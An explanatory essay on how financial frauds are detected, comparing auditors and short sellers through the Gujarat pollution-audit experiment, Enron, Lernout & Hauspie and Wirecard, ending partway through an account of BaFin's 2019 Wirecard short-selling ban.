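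A bank that lent to Wirecard is also suing Wirecard's auditor, EY, according to Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026). A US court dismissed American investors' claims against EY's German firm in December 2023 for lack of jurisdiction. In November 2025 the investors dropped their claims against Wirecard and its former chief executive, telling the same court that there was no money to recover, as Bloomberg Law's *Wirecard Investors Drop Fraud Case as Recovery Money Fizzles Out* (2025) reports. More than six years after the collapse, EY still does not know how much its mistake will cost.

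### Would it be enough to change who pays the auditor?

Perhaps investors need only an auditor who doesn't depend on the client, not an adversary. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this idea on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. As with company accounts, the factory chooses and pays the auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories that kept the old system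 reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit at a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and left the other 240 as they were. The new rules had four parts:

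- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back without warning and repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

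Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a spotless report would have looked odd. Under the new rules, such false reports were 80% less likely. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

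The factories also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one, although they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the usual price. The re-checks probably mattered a lot, because without them an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still made up the readings.

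How much of this applies to company accounts depends on why the audit failed. The auditors in Gujarat could have found the truth by taking a measurement, but their clients gave them a reason not to. Andersen was in a fairly similar position, and a firm that Enron could neither hire nor dismiss might well have listened to Carl Bass. A re-check could also have worked at Wirecard, if a second firm had written to the bank. If Lernout & Hauspie's account is right, though, its auditors asked and got false answers, and an independent auditor who asked the same questions would have got them too.

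There is some evidence from finance that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The two disagreed more about the same companies when the borrower-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Even so, hardly anyone has tried the Gujarat rules elsewhere. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors. After Enron, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, which three former SEC chairmen had supported, and companies still pay their own auditors.

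### What auditors can do that short sellers can't

An auditor can open the ledger, read the contracts, count the stock in the warehouse and question the staff. An outsider such as a short seller may see no sign of a few fraudulent entries in otherwise honest accounts, but an auditor has at least a chance of finding them.

Auditors can also stop a fraud quickly. Short sellers had bet against Wirecard since 2008 without bringing it down, but it filed for insolvency a week after announcing that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. EY should have looked properly years earlier, but investors, who could not check short sellers' accusations themselves, reacted at once when the auditor would not sign the accounts.

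An auditor examines a company whether or not anyone suspects it or sees a profit in exposing it. That includes companies whose shares are thinly traded or that nobody will lend. Since most companies are probably honest most of the time, much of an auditor's work is confirming that nothing is wrong, which no short seller would pay for.

The frauds and mistakes that audits prevent are also hard to count. An executive who considers inventing a sale but decides the auditor would notice leaves no trace, and neither does a mistake that the company corrects before publishing its accounts, so only audit failures become famous. The cleaner factories in Gujarat are a rare case in which researchers could measure the effect, because some expected honest reports and others did not.

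Short sellers depend on auditors' work. A short seller who compares a company's profit with its cash relies on the auditor to get most of the other figures right. Without audits, she would have far more false numbers to find but much less to check them against.

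## What short sellers saw at Enron and Lernout and Hauspie

Jim Chanos found his main reason to bet against Enron in its 1999 accounts, which Arthur Andersen had approved. Chanos ran Kynikos Associates, a New York fund that specialised in short selling and managed more than $1 billion. None of its seven investment staff was a lawyer or certified accountant, and none had ever dealt with Enron. They worked from public documents. Marc Cohodes, a partner in the hedge fund Rocker Partners, came to distrust Lernout & Hauspie by trying its software.

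Chanos explained his reasoning to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in February 2002, two months after Enron's bankruptcy. He dated most of the steps, so his testimony is easy to compare with events. But by then he knew Enron had collapsed, and he may have forgotten evidence against his view.

### Profits booked in advance

In October 2000 a friend asked Chanos whether he had seen an article by Jonathan Weil in the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. Weil pointed out that Enron and other energy traders used gain-on-sale accounting, in which a company estimates the profit a deal will bring over its whole life and records all of it on the day it signs.

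Suppose a company signs a ten-year contract to supply electricity and expects to make $10 million a year from it. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so the company discounts the later years, here at 8% a year. The ten payments are together worth

10/1.08 + 10/1.08² + … + 10/1.08¹⁰ ≈ $67 million

and the company reports a $67 million profit at once, though it hasn't received anything yet. If it expects $15 million a year instead, it can report $101 million. No outsider can easily prove that guess wrong, since it depends on the price of electricity ten years from now.

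A year later, the company has to admit that the right figure was $10 million a year. The remaining nine years are worth $62.5 million, not the $93.7 million in its accounts, so it must write off about $31 million. To report the same profit as the year before, it now needs about $130 million from new contracts, which means signing bigger deals or making more optimistic estimates.

Chanos had seen other companies use the method, and in his experience managers could not resist generous assumptions. When the assumptions failed, they covered the shortfall with new and larger deals. Joe Barton, a Texas congressman on the committee who owned Enron shares, had taken six accounting courses, but he spent an hour with Enron's annual report without working out what the company was doing.

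### A return of 7%

Any company that used gain-on-sale accounting might have been exaggerating its profits. To find out whether Enron was a bad investment, Kynikos read Enron's SEC annual report for 1999 and calculated the company's return on capital, the yearly profit on each dollar that lenders and shareholders had put in. It was about 7 cents before tax.

Chanos then compared this with Enron's cost of capital, the yearly return that those lenders and shareholders required. He thought it was likely above 7% and probably closer to 9%. On $1 billion of capital, a 7% return is $70 million a year, but a 9% cost of capital requires $90 million. By this measure, Enron wasn't really making any money, although it reported profits.

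Enron's return was only 7%, even though it dominated its market and recorded years of future profit in advance, which should have made the return look too high. Chanos thought of Enron as a kind of energy-trading hedge fund, and 7% was a very poor return for one.

But a low return on capital does not prove fraud. The 9% cost of capital was Chanos's estimate, and if the true cost was 7%, the gap disappears. A company may also earn little from new businesses at first. The calculation was better evidence that Enron's shares were too expensive, because only fast-growing profits could justify their price. In his written testimony, Chanos listed three kinds of company he bet against: those that overstated their earnings, those with a flawed business plan and outright frauds. He gave Enron as an example of the first kind, even though he was writing after its collapse.

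Another witness at the hearing gave some support to his view of the trading business. David Sokol, the head of MidAmerican Energy, said that Enron had handled roughly a quarter of US trading in natural gas and electricity. When it failed, other traders took over the business within about a day and prices hardly moved. Sokol concluded that Enron could not have been making much money on those trades, or its rivals would have been slower to offer the same terms. As an energy executive he was not neutral about Enron, but he based his conclusion on how the market behaved, not on Enron's accounts.

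### From November 2000 to the bankruptcy

Kynikos began shorting Enron's shares in November 2000. Besides the low return, Chanos had three reasons for doubt at that point.

Enron's accounts included notes about deals with "related parties", chiefly partnerships run by Andrew Fastow, an Enron executive. The short seller Jim Chanos found it strange that an executive ran businesses that seemed to exist to trade with his own company. Chanos and his staff read the notes repeatedly but could not tell how the deals affected Enron's finances.

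They also worried that senior executives were selling a lot of Enron shares. Executives sell for many innocent reasons, such as buying a house, and Chanos did not think the sales were damning by themselves.

The last reason was Enron's valuation of its new business of trading broadband capacity (space on fibre-optic networks), which he could compare with those of other companies. Enron told analysts that the business could be worth $20 to $30 a share, or at least a quarter of its share price at the end of 2000. Kynikos was already betting against telecoms companies because the industry had built far too much capacity, and their shares had crashed. Enron's valuation did not reflect that crash.

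In the table below, the share prices are approximate.

| When | Chanos | Press and other events | Enron's share price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2000 | Reads Weil's article, starts shorting in November | Enron promotes its broadband business | $83 at the end of December |
| January to March 2001 | Invites analysts to discuss Enron, presents the case to other short sellers | Fortune publishes Bethany McLean's "Is Enron Overpriced?" | $58 at the end of March |
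| August 2001 | Increases the short position | The chief executive, Jeff Skilling, resigns | $43 on the day he resigned |
| October to December 2001 | | The Wall Street Journal reports on the partnerships, the SEC investigates, Enron files for bankruptcy | Under $1 by the end of November |

Most of the analysts who came to see Chanos in early 2001 were recommending Enron's shares. Many conceded that there was no way to analyse the company and that buying its shares was a matter of trust. One called its profits a "black box" but saw no reason to argue as long as the company delivered them. Chanos thought the analysts could not be objective because Enron paid large fees to the banks they worked for. Rick Boucher, another member of the committee, complained that analysts had still been recommending the shares a few months before the hearing.

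That February, the New York Times reported that Enron had charged customers in California a fee for taking on the risk that the companies generating their power would fail to deliver. When most of those companies went bankrupt, Enron used a little-noticed clause in its contracts to return that risk to the customers. One of Chanos's staff remarked that Enron never seemed able to admit to a losing trade.

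Over the following months several senior executives left, and the others kept selling shares. Skilling resigned as chief executive in August, citing personal reasons. Chanos thought Skilling had designed the company, and he saw the sudden, unexplained exit as the worst sign of all. By then a short seller who had sold at $83 had made about $40 a share before fees, though investors still did not know what the related parties had been doing.

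### What Chanos did not know

The board's inquiry under William Powers, which began in October 2001, could read contracts and question staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* reports the inquiry's estimate that deals with the partnerships had inflated profits for the year to September 2001 by almost $1 billion. Chanos had noticed that the partnerships existed and that an executive ran them, but he did not know that they were hiding losses on this scale or enriching the people who ran and invested in them. Salon's *Enron execs blamed* (2002) describes investments of about $6,000 that paid out $1 million.

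Chanos couldn't decipher the notes because Enron's managers had deliberately made them obscure. CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes Powers's panel as saying that the managers "spent considerable time and effort" on telling shareholders as little as possible about the partnerships. The law required Enron to mention the deals, but its descriptions baffled even professional readers. Chanos treated the obscurity as a warning, but he could not have worked out the size of the losses from the notes.

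He was right to bet against Enron, though he didn't know most of what was wrong with it. His case did not depend on the partnerships, and he could probably have made money even if they had all been run honestly.

### Who brought Enron down?

Chanos told the committee that short sellers, journalists or both had uncovered almost every major American financial fraud of the previous ten years. At Enron, the contributions of short sellers and journalists are hard to separate. Weil's article gave Chanos the idea of looking at the company. By McLean's later account, Chanos suggested that she look at it too, though she did her own reporting. The number of Enron shares sold short began to rise after Chanos presented his case in February 2001, but the effect was small at first, and most shareholders took no notice.

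Kynikos could not have pushed the price down much by itself. At the end of 2000 Enron was worth more than $60 billion, so even a bet of Kynikos's entire $1 billion would have amounted to less than 2% of the shares. But a falling price did harm Enron, whoever caused it. The Raptors could cover Enron's losses only with Enron's own shares, so when the price fell, they could no longer pay. By the summer of 2001 traders were saying that a lower price might leave Enron short of cash.

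Enron collapsed after the press reports on the partnerships in October 2001, the SEC's inquiry and a restatement that removed nearly $600 million of past profit. Tauzin, the committee's chairman, said that the SEC had not carried out a meaningful review of Enron's filings between 1997 and 2001. Some journalists had published doubts before Weil did. The South China Morning Post noted in 2002 that reports about Enron's accounting had appeared as early as 1999. In the same article, the short seller Bill Fleckenstein said that few people had listened because the public was willing to believe anything that would make it rich.

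### Software that did not work

Marc Cohodes, whose son has cerebral palsy, hoped in early 1998 that Lernout & Hauspie's speech recognition software might help in his son's treatment. He found that the software did not work as the company claimed, and he told his colleagues at Rocker.

Sheridan (2007), the judge in a lawsuit that Rocker later brought, describes what happened next in detail in *Rocker Management, LLC v. Lernout & Hauspie Speech Products N.V.* Rocker had other doubts, all based on public information. The company's managers had previously run Quarterdeck, a technology firm that collapsed after buying too many other companies, and they seemed to be repeating the mistake. Rocker also thought that few customers would want the products. Rocker sold its first 75,000 shares short on 24 July 1998.

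Trying the product gave Rocker a reason to ask who was buying the software and why sales were growing so quickly. It did not show that the accounts were false, since plenty of mediocre software sells well.

By January 1999 David Rocker, who ran the fund, thought Lernout & Hauspie's dealings with Brussels Translation Group were part of the answer. Investors had set up this firm to develop translation software, and it paid Lernout & Hauspie to do much of the work. In an email to Cohodes, Rocker described the arrangement as a circular flow of money.

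Suppose a software company using this trick spends $10 million developing a product. Normally it would report a $10 million cost. Instead, friendly investors set up a separate firm that pays it $12 million to do the work, so it reports $12 million of revenue and a $2 million profit. A year later, the company buys the firm for $15 million. The investors make a profit, and the company records the purchase as an asset and can spread its cost over many years. It has paid out $13 million more than it received, but its accounts for the first year show a profit.

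David Rocker struggled to explain this to stock analysts. In September 1999 he told two at the bank Lehman Brothers that the problem was not that the company was recording revenue too early. When a sale is recorded too early, the customer's money still arrives eventually, but this company was turning its own costs into revenue, and no real customer was ever going to pay. A colleague of Rocker's later talked to one of the analysts and complained that the analyst still thought it was a question of timing.

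The SEC later agreed with Rocker about these deals. In October 2002 it sued Lernout & Hauspie for fraud. The company had recorded more than $60 million of revenue from Brussels Translation Group and a similar firm, which the SEC called disguised loans (*The Commission Files Accounting Fraud Action against Lernout & Hauspie Speech Products*, 2002).

### Two years of warnings

In spring 1999 Rocker began trying to persuade others. Cohodes told a reporter at the financial website TheStreet.com that Lernout & Hauspie was "the fraud of all frauds". David Rocker wrote to Goldman Sachs, Barron's and CNBC, and on 1 July he urged Richard Sauer of the SEC to act. When Barron's printed his accusations on 19 July, the share price did not seem to react. He and Cohodes wrote to the SEC at least four more times between January and March 2000, once to its chairman.

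Others besides short sellers doubted Lernout and Hauspie, though the prevailing view was enthusiastic. In early 1999, the Wall Street Journal published a Goldman Sachs analyst's allegation that the company was overstating its profits, according to VRT NWS's *Jo Lernout and Pol Hauspie convicted of fraud*.

On 28 December 1999 Lernout and Hauspie said it was having great success in South Korea, where Samsung Securities, Hyundai Securities and other well-known financial firms had bought its software. In February the investment bank SG Cowen, which had helped the company sell its shares, rated them a "strong buy". The share price rose from about $38 at the start of December to $116.88 in early March.

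One of Rocker's staff had already noticed odd sales growth in a filing the company made in January. In the first nine months of 1999, sales had grown by about 12% in the United States and 13% in Europe, but in the Far East they had gone from $4.2 million to $87.3 million. David Rocker pointed out to a Lehman analyst that the figures could be right only if the company had done more business in Korea in three weeks of December than in Europe in the whole quarter.

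Rocker was right but could not keep its short position. The two sides in the lawsuit disagreed about its positions, so the table gives both ends of the range.

| Date | Shares that Rocker had sold short |
| --- | --- |
| End of September 1998 | About 452,000 |
| End of January 1999 | About 1.14 million |
| End of June 1999 | 1.51 to 1.66 million |
| End of December 1999 | About 1.19 million |
| February 2000 | 0.26 to 0.80 million |
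| End of August 2000 | 0.63 to 1.70 million |
| End of November 2000 | 1.07 to 2.13 million |

Part of the disagreement from May 2000 onwards is probably due to a share split, in which the company replaced each share with two.

In early 2000, while David Rocker's fund was writing to the chairman of the SEC about one of the most flagrant abuses Rocker had seen in 30 years, it was closing most of its short position. Rocker said the rise in the share price had forced the fund to buy. Anyone who sold short at $38 and bought back at $116.88 lost $79 a share, or $7.9 million on 100,000 shares.

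Rocker also hadn't originally bet on the Korean fraud, since the SEC dates the false Korean sales from September 1999, more than a year after Rocker's first short sale. Those sales raised the share price before they destroyed the company, so a short seller who correctly spots one fraud may lose money because of a later one.

### Asking the customers

In 2000, Lernout & Hauspie disclosed more about its Korean business, which allowed journalists to do the same calculation as Rocker's staff. According to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, Herb Greenberg of TheStreet.com noticed that quarterly sales in Korea had jumped from $97,000 to $58.9 million in a year and made up almost half of the company's total. Greenberg's former assistant, Jesse Eisinger, had since moved to the Wall Street Journal.

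For an article published on 8 August, the Journal contacted the customers that Lernout & Hauspie had named and asked what they had bought. Samsung Securities said it had bought nothing. Lernout & Hauspie had put its revenue from Hyundai Securities and a Korean bank at $5 million to $10 million, but the Journal found purchases of only about $1 million. The company's market value fell by $1 billion.

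Anyone with a telephone and a Korean speaker could have made these inquiries. They worked because the company could falsify its own records much more easily than the answers of Samsung Securities. (It did manage to fool its auditors with staff who posed as customers, but it could not arrange that for every journalist who called a large, well-known firm.)

Another journalist made a similar check and got the opposite result. The Register's *L&H returns fire as the class actions roll in* (2000) describes a trip to Seoul, where the writer saw more than 300 workplaces and spoke to about 20 executives and senior staff. He also visited four customers, who confirmed what the company had said about them. He concluded there were "no signs of hanky panky".

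A company can have real customers and a busy office and still inflate its sales. Lernout & Hauspie did have a Korean business, but it was much smaller than the company reported. The Register did not ask the four customers how much they had spent, and it doesn't explain how it chose them. If half the names on a list are false, four chosen at random will all be real about 6% of the time, but a company that suggests whom to visit can make sure that all four are real.

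### What the inquiries and the courts found

In August, Lernout & Hauspie hired KPMG for a special audit, which its chief executive, Gaston Bastiaens, said would prove the Korean sales genuine. He had lost his job by the end of the month. In September the company disclosed an SEC investigation, and its shares dropped from $28.82 to $15.08, according to Computable. In November it admitted to "errors and irregularities" and said it would restate two and a half years of accounts. IT World Canada's *Speech maker plans to sue banks and former CEO* reports that the company also discovered $97.5 million missing from its Korean bank accounts shortly before it filed for bankruptcy that month.

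The cash was missing because of deals in which the Korean unit sold unpaid customer bills to banks. The company had left the money on deposit with the banks as security, and the banks kept it when no customers paid. The SEC also found a second method, in which other firms took over contracts from the original customers, borrowed against the Korean unit's own assets and used the loans to pay the unit what those customers owed.

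In December 2000, KPMG's Belgian firm wrote to Lernout and Hauspie's chairman and accused senior officials of conspiring to falsify information for their own benefit (CNNfn, *L&H gets searing audits*, 2000).

Lernout and Hauspie had to cancel 47 Korean contracts worth $114 million. In May 2001 it announced that it was removing $373 million of the $535 million in revenue it had reported for 1998 through 2000. The correction reduced its 1999 sales from $344.2 million to $169.5 million, which turned a reported 63% rise over the previous year into a 20% fall.

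Rocker hadn't seen everything. The SEC's complaint covers a group of shell companies, mostly in Singapore, that supposedly developed software for regional languages. Lernout & Hauspie recorded $110.5 million of revenue from them in 1998 and 1999, more than from the deals Rocker had spotted. The messages Sheridan quotes do not mention these companies, though they do include Rocker's later accusation that the Korean business was a sham.

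In September 2010 the court of appeal in Ghent convicted the founders, Jo Lernout and Pol Hauspie, and two managers, Bastiaens and Nico Willaert, of falsifying accounts and manipulating the share price. VRT NWS reports that the founders and Willaert each got three years in prison plus two suspended, while Bastiaens got two years plus three suspended. Belgium usually does not enforce prison terms of up to three years, so they could expect ankle tags instead. The court did not find against KPMG or Dexia, the company's bank.

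The Brussels Times' *20 years on* reports that more than ten years later, the same court ordered six former directors to pay €655 million. About €47 million was for cheated shareholders, and most of the rest was for the administrator handling the company's affairs. The directors are unlikely to have nearly that much money.

### Was there a conspiracy?

During the dispute over the Korean sales, Bastiaens blamed short sellers, and some loyal shareholders believed there was a plot involving Cohodes. After his arrest, Lernout blamed the CIA, according to The Brussels Times' *Another year's delay for victims of 20-year-old fraud case*.

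Some of the suspicions had a basis. The Register pointed out in August 2000 that Rocker owned about 10% of TheStreet.com, which had published many hostile articles by Greenberg about Lernout & Hauspie without disclosing the stake. Rocker also paid for weekly slots on an internet radio station, where Cohodes attacked Lernout & Hauspie's managers. Rocker's SEC filing showed that it owned 562,700 Lernout & Hauspie shares as well, and The Register suggested that the fund could sell them in thin trading to push the price down. But funds also own shares to limit the risk on a short position, so the holding was weak evidence of such a plan. The Register said it had no reason to believe that anyone was acting in concert.

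Readers of Greenberg's articles should have known about Rocker's stake, but even if they had known everything about his interests, they would not have known whether Samsung Securities had bought any software. Lernout and Hauspie's defenders spent their time on the critics' motives when they could have settled the Journal's claim with a few calls.

The SEC may have made a similar mistake. David Rocker first wrote to it in July 1999, but Lernout & Hauspie did not announce an SEC inquiry until September 2000, six weeks after the Journal's article. Sauer, who received Rocker's letter and later wrote a book about his twelve years at the agency, believes the SEC harms itself and the public when it ignores short sellers, according to Proxy Partisans (2010), a blog about shareholder campaigns. Sheridan could not explain why no one acted on the tips sooner, though he noted that hedge funds did not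 have the best reputation. Rocker may also have hurt his case by repeatedly calling the company a fraud, a sham and a scam in his messages.

Rocker seems to have had little direct effect on the share price. Nothing happened when Barron's printed Rocker's accusations, but the company lost $1 billion in value when the Journal reported that a named customer denied buying anything. Part of the reason must be that newspapers don't profit from falling prices. The Journal's evidence was also much simpler, because readers did not have to understand how a company can disguise costs as revenue.

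Rocker may have had more effect indirectly. Cohodes had been telling TheStreet.com about Lernout & Hauspie since April 1999, and a journalist there drew attention to Korea. But the Korean figures were striking enough for anyone to notice, and the Journal might have made its calls even without Rocker. Journalists probably could not have uncovered the secret agreements with the Korean banks, which took investigators who could read bank records and contracts.

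### Can a short seller sue over a fraud it suspected?

In 2000 Rocker sued Lernout & Hauspie, several of its managers, KPMG and Cowen under American securities law to recover what it had lost when the false Korean sales drove up the share price.

Investors who sue for fraud in the United States must show that they relied on the false statement. Ordinary shareholders usually don't have to prove this directly, because courts presume that the lie affected the share price and that the buyer trusted the price. The presumption doesn't fit short sellers well, since they bet that the price is wrong.

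In *Zlotnick v. TIE Communications* (1988), the appeals court that covers New Jersey decided that short sellers do not get the presumption of reliance but may try to prove reliance another way. A short seller can argue that she trusted the market to correct the price in time and that the lies prevented that correction. For instance, she might show that the price rose so far that she could no longer bear the risk and had to buy back shares.

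The defendants cited Rocker's own messages, arguing that somebody who had called the accounts bogus in April 1999 could not have trusted the market to be honest in early 2000. Rocker replied that its suspicions in 1999 were about Brussels Translation Group, while its losses came from a separate fraud in Korea. Sheridan rejected this distinction in 2007. In his view, a short seller who knows of any substantial fraud at a company can't reasonably rely on the market in its shares after that, and the courts should not insure her against a risk she chose to take.

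But Rocker had first shorted the stock in July 1998, when it may have thought only that the company was badly run and its shares too expensive. Sheridan left a jury to decide when Rocker's suspicion became knowledge, and he explained how the answer would affect each trade.

| When Rocker learned of the fraud | What happens to its claim |
| --- | --- |
| After it bought the shares back | It can try to prove reliance |
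| After it sold short, but before it bought back | It can try to prove reliance |
| Before it sold short | It cannot recover its loss |

The judge also ruled that Rocker must subtract its gains on Lernout & Hauspie from its losses. Rocker was still short when the company collapsed, and the judge could not tell from the disputed figures whether Rocker had lost money overall. He refused to dismiss the case, but he gave both sides the chance to ask the appeals court about reliance and the calculation of losses.

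If other courts follow this approach, short sellers who warn people about a fraud will find it harder to get compensation. On 17 September 1999 David Rocker apologised to a CNBC journalist for bothering him again and added that "this fraud is documentable". A more cautious fund that kept its opinion to itself would have had a better claim in court.

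## Wirecard and Germany's 2019 short-selling ban

Wirecard's critics risked more than David Rocker, whose outspokenness had weakened his fund's lawsuit against Lernout & Hauspie. Munich prosecutors investigated short sellers and journalists for market manipulation, and in February 2019 the German financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions in the company's shares. Sixteen months later, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist.

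Wirecard, a payment processor based near Munich, started out serving pornography and gambling sites. When a customer pays an online shop by card, a payment processor collects the money from the card network, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the shop. At its peak in 2018 Wirecard was worth €24 billion, according to The Irish Times (2024), and that September it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 biggest and most heavily traded shares.

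### Undisclosed bets in 2008

In 2008 an official of the Schutzgemeinschaft der Kapitalanleger (SdK), which represents small shareholders, accused Wirecard of publishing misleading accounts. He and another man had bet against the shares without disclosing it, and German authorities prosecuted them both for this. Wirecard hired EY to examine the accounts and soon made it the regular auditor.

The prosecution dealt with what the two men had hidden, and no court examined whether they were right about the accounts. BaFin nevertheless regarded the 2008 episode as a "short attack" on a German company, and in 2019 it cited the episode as one of its reasons for the ban.

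### What the Financial Times noticed

In April 2015 Dan McCrum of the Financial Times (FT) began a series of blog articles called "House of Wirecard". ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), the EU markets regulator's review of how German authorities had handled Wirecard, summarizes his case.

McCrum started with a puzzle about what Wirecard owed and was owed. Card networks owe a payment processor money that it in turn owes to shops, so the two sums should be similar. They were about equal in Wirecard's group accounts. But in some places, such as Dubai, where Wirecard had no licence and worked through other processors, the matching debts seemed to be missing from its subsidiaries' accounts. This discrepancy was too technical for most newspaper readers to understand or act on.

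He also asked why Wirecard had agreed to pay €330 million for a group of Indian payment businesses when a valuation a year earlier had put the main assets at €46 million. In January 2018 the FT reported that a fund in Mauritius, whose owners it could not identify, had bought the most important of these businesses for $37 million. Six weeks later the fund sold it to Wirecard, together with a loss-making chain of currency-exchange kiosks, for $326 million.

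The newspaper suspected round-tripping, the circular flow of money that David Rocker had noticed at Lernout & Hauspie. If part of the price had come back to Wirecard as payment for its services, Wirecard would have recorded that money as revenue and the cost as an investment in India.

Two German bodies were responsible for checking such claims. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation, examined companies' accounts first, and BaFin normally stepped in only after FREP had finished. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had picked by sampling and rotation, when a whistleblower brought it the puzzle about debts in 2016. It concluded that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. When Manager Magazin, a German business monthly, repeated the doubts in February 2017, BaFin asked FREP within a day whether they changed its view, and FREP said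 they did not.

### The Zatarra report

In February 2016 Zatarra Research released its first publication, a 101-page report on Wirecard by Fraser Perring and Matthew Earl. They alleged fraud and said they had new evidence that Wirecard had helped offshore poker sites launder betting money into the United States, where online gambling was illegal. Perring had bet that Wirecard's shares would fall, and they plunged.

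Zatarra was right that Wirecard was dishonest, but it built its case mainly on money laundering. ESMA ranks the main allegations by how much they had to do with the collapse. It puts the invented business in Asia, which Zatarra had not uncovered, first and money laundering last. Some of Zatarra's evidence was also guilt by association. Whistleblower Network News gives the example of a manager at a Wirecard subsidiary who, according to Zatarra, had set up two Swiss companies with a man under investigation for helping money launderers, which proves little about Wirecard even if true.

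Munich prosecutors had already opened a money-laundering investigation in 2010 and found no wrongdoing after two years, and police had searched Wirecard's offices in December 2015 at the request of the US Justice Department. So BaFin had some grounds for thinking that Zatarra's main accusation was not new. BaFin's next actions are harder to defend. The fullest account of them is Focus Malaysia's *Germany's long, lonely campaign*, a reprint of a July 2020 Reuters investigation that draws on confidential documents.

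- On 1 April 2016 Wirecard's lawyers asked BaFin whether it was acting against short sellers. BaFin replied that it was investigating possible market manipulation. (It says that the prompt for this had come from elsewhere.)
- On 12 May BaFin sent Munich prosecutors a 45-page report that named 37 investors as suspects.
- A few months later the prosecutors asked Britain's Financial Conduct Authority for help. The British officials replied that trading patterns and anonymous emails were not enough for a search warrant.
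- In September 2017 BaFin sent the prosecutors another nine pages on the suspects' positions and possible profits.

BaFin accepted that the Zatarra report was factually accurate but called it misleading because it stressed incriminating facts and left out those that supported Wirecard. Nearly every short report is selective in this way, and Wirecard's own announcements were selective in the company's favor. As evidence on Wirecard's side, BaFin cited chief executive Markus Braun's purchases of Wirecard shares, which it took as a sign of his faith in the company.

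Earl says he called BaFin's whistleblower line in January 2017, but the person who answered claimed not to speak good English and hung up when he tried again. Prosecutors dropped his case in July 2018 without giving a reason. Perring's case lasted until spring 2020, when a Munich court agreed to end it if he paid a low five-digit sum in euros to charity, Reuters reported. German courts often close minor cases this way, without deciding guilt.

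Wirecard's shares cost roughly €40 before the Zatarra report came out and €167 at the end of January 2019. A short seller who acted on the report at €40 and held on until then would also have lost about €127 a share, roughly three times what she received from the sale.

### Forged contracts in Singapore

The FT got much better evidence in 2018. Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, had arranged for an outside law firm, Rajah & Tann, to investigate suspicious deals there. After Wirecard pushed him out, he passed documents to the newspaper. (He did not reveal his identity until 2021.)

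On 30 January 2019 the FT reported that Wirecard suspected a senior executive in Singapore of using forged and backdated contracts. It published a second article on 1 February and a third on 7 February. In a preliminary report, Rajah & Tann had described what looked like serious offences of forgery or falsification of accounts. The documents also showed about $37 million moving in and out of Wirecard's subsidiaries and outside firms in seven sets of complicated transactions.

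Readers could follow this more easily than the puzzle about debts, and the source was the company's own lawyers. The shares opened at €167 on the day of the first article and closed at about €99 on 15 February. Wirecard had 123.5 million shares, so its market value had fallen by roughly €8.4 billion. Short selling rose sharply. *Germany bans Wirecard 'shorting' as prosecutors probe FT journalist* (Schuetze, 2019) reported that the proportion of Wirecard's shares out on loan had risen from 3.5% at the start of February to 12.8%.

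### What BaFin prohibited

BaFin worked on its response over the weekend after Friday, 15 February, notified ESMA on Sunday, and published its order on Monday. BaFin's *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019) prohibited anyone in the world from opening or increasing a net short position in Wirecard's shares until midnight on 18 April.

Selling shares without first borrowing them was already illegal across the EU. The new rule also covered sales of borrowed shares, along with options and other contracts that pay out when the price falls. It restricted only net short positions, so it was narrower than a ban on all short sales.

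| Investor's position on 18 February | What she wants to do | Legal under the ban? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owns 1,000 shares | Sell 1,000 borrowed shares as a hedge | Yes, her net short position is zero |
| Owns 1,000 shares | Sell 1,500 borrowed shares | No |
| Owns nothing | Buy put options on Wirecard | No |
| Owns nothing | Sell short and buy back the same day | No |
| Net short by 5,000 shares | Do nothing, or buy some back | Yes |
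| Net short by 5,000 shares | Sell another 100 short | No |
| Owns nothing | Bet against the whole DAX | Yes |

BaFin's ban let existing short sellers keep or reduce their positions but not increase them, and it barred others from opening new short positions. Market makers were exempt. This was the first time BaFin had imposed such a ban on a single company's shares.

BaFin based the ban on Article 20 of the EU Short Selling Regulation, which sets two conditions. There must be adverse events that seriously threaten financial stability or market confidence, and the measure must be necessary to deal with that threat without harming market efficiency out of proportion to its benefits. Article 23 also lets a regulator restrict short selling after a steep price fall, but only for a few days, which BaFin thought too short to help.

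### BaFin's reasons and ESMA's approval

BaFin argued in its order that the fall in Wirecard's share price had caused massive uncertainty, and that more short selling could turn the fall into a downward spiral and damage confidence in German markets generally. BaFin mentions the accusations from Singapore in a single sentence, as the trigger for a drop in the price. It names no other company whose shares had suffered.

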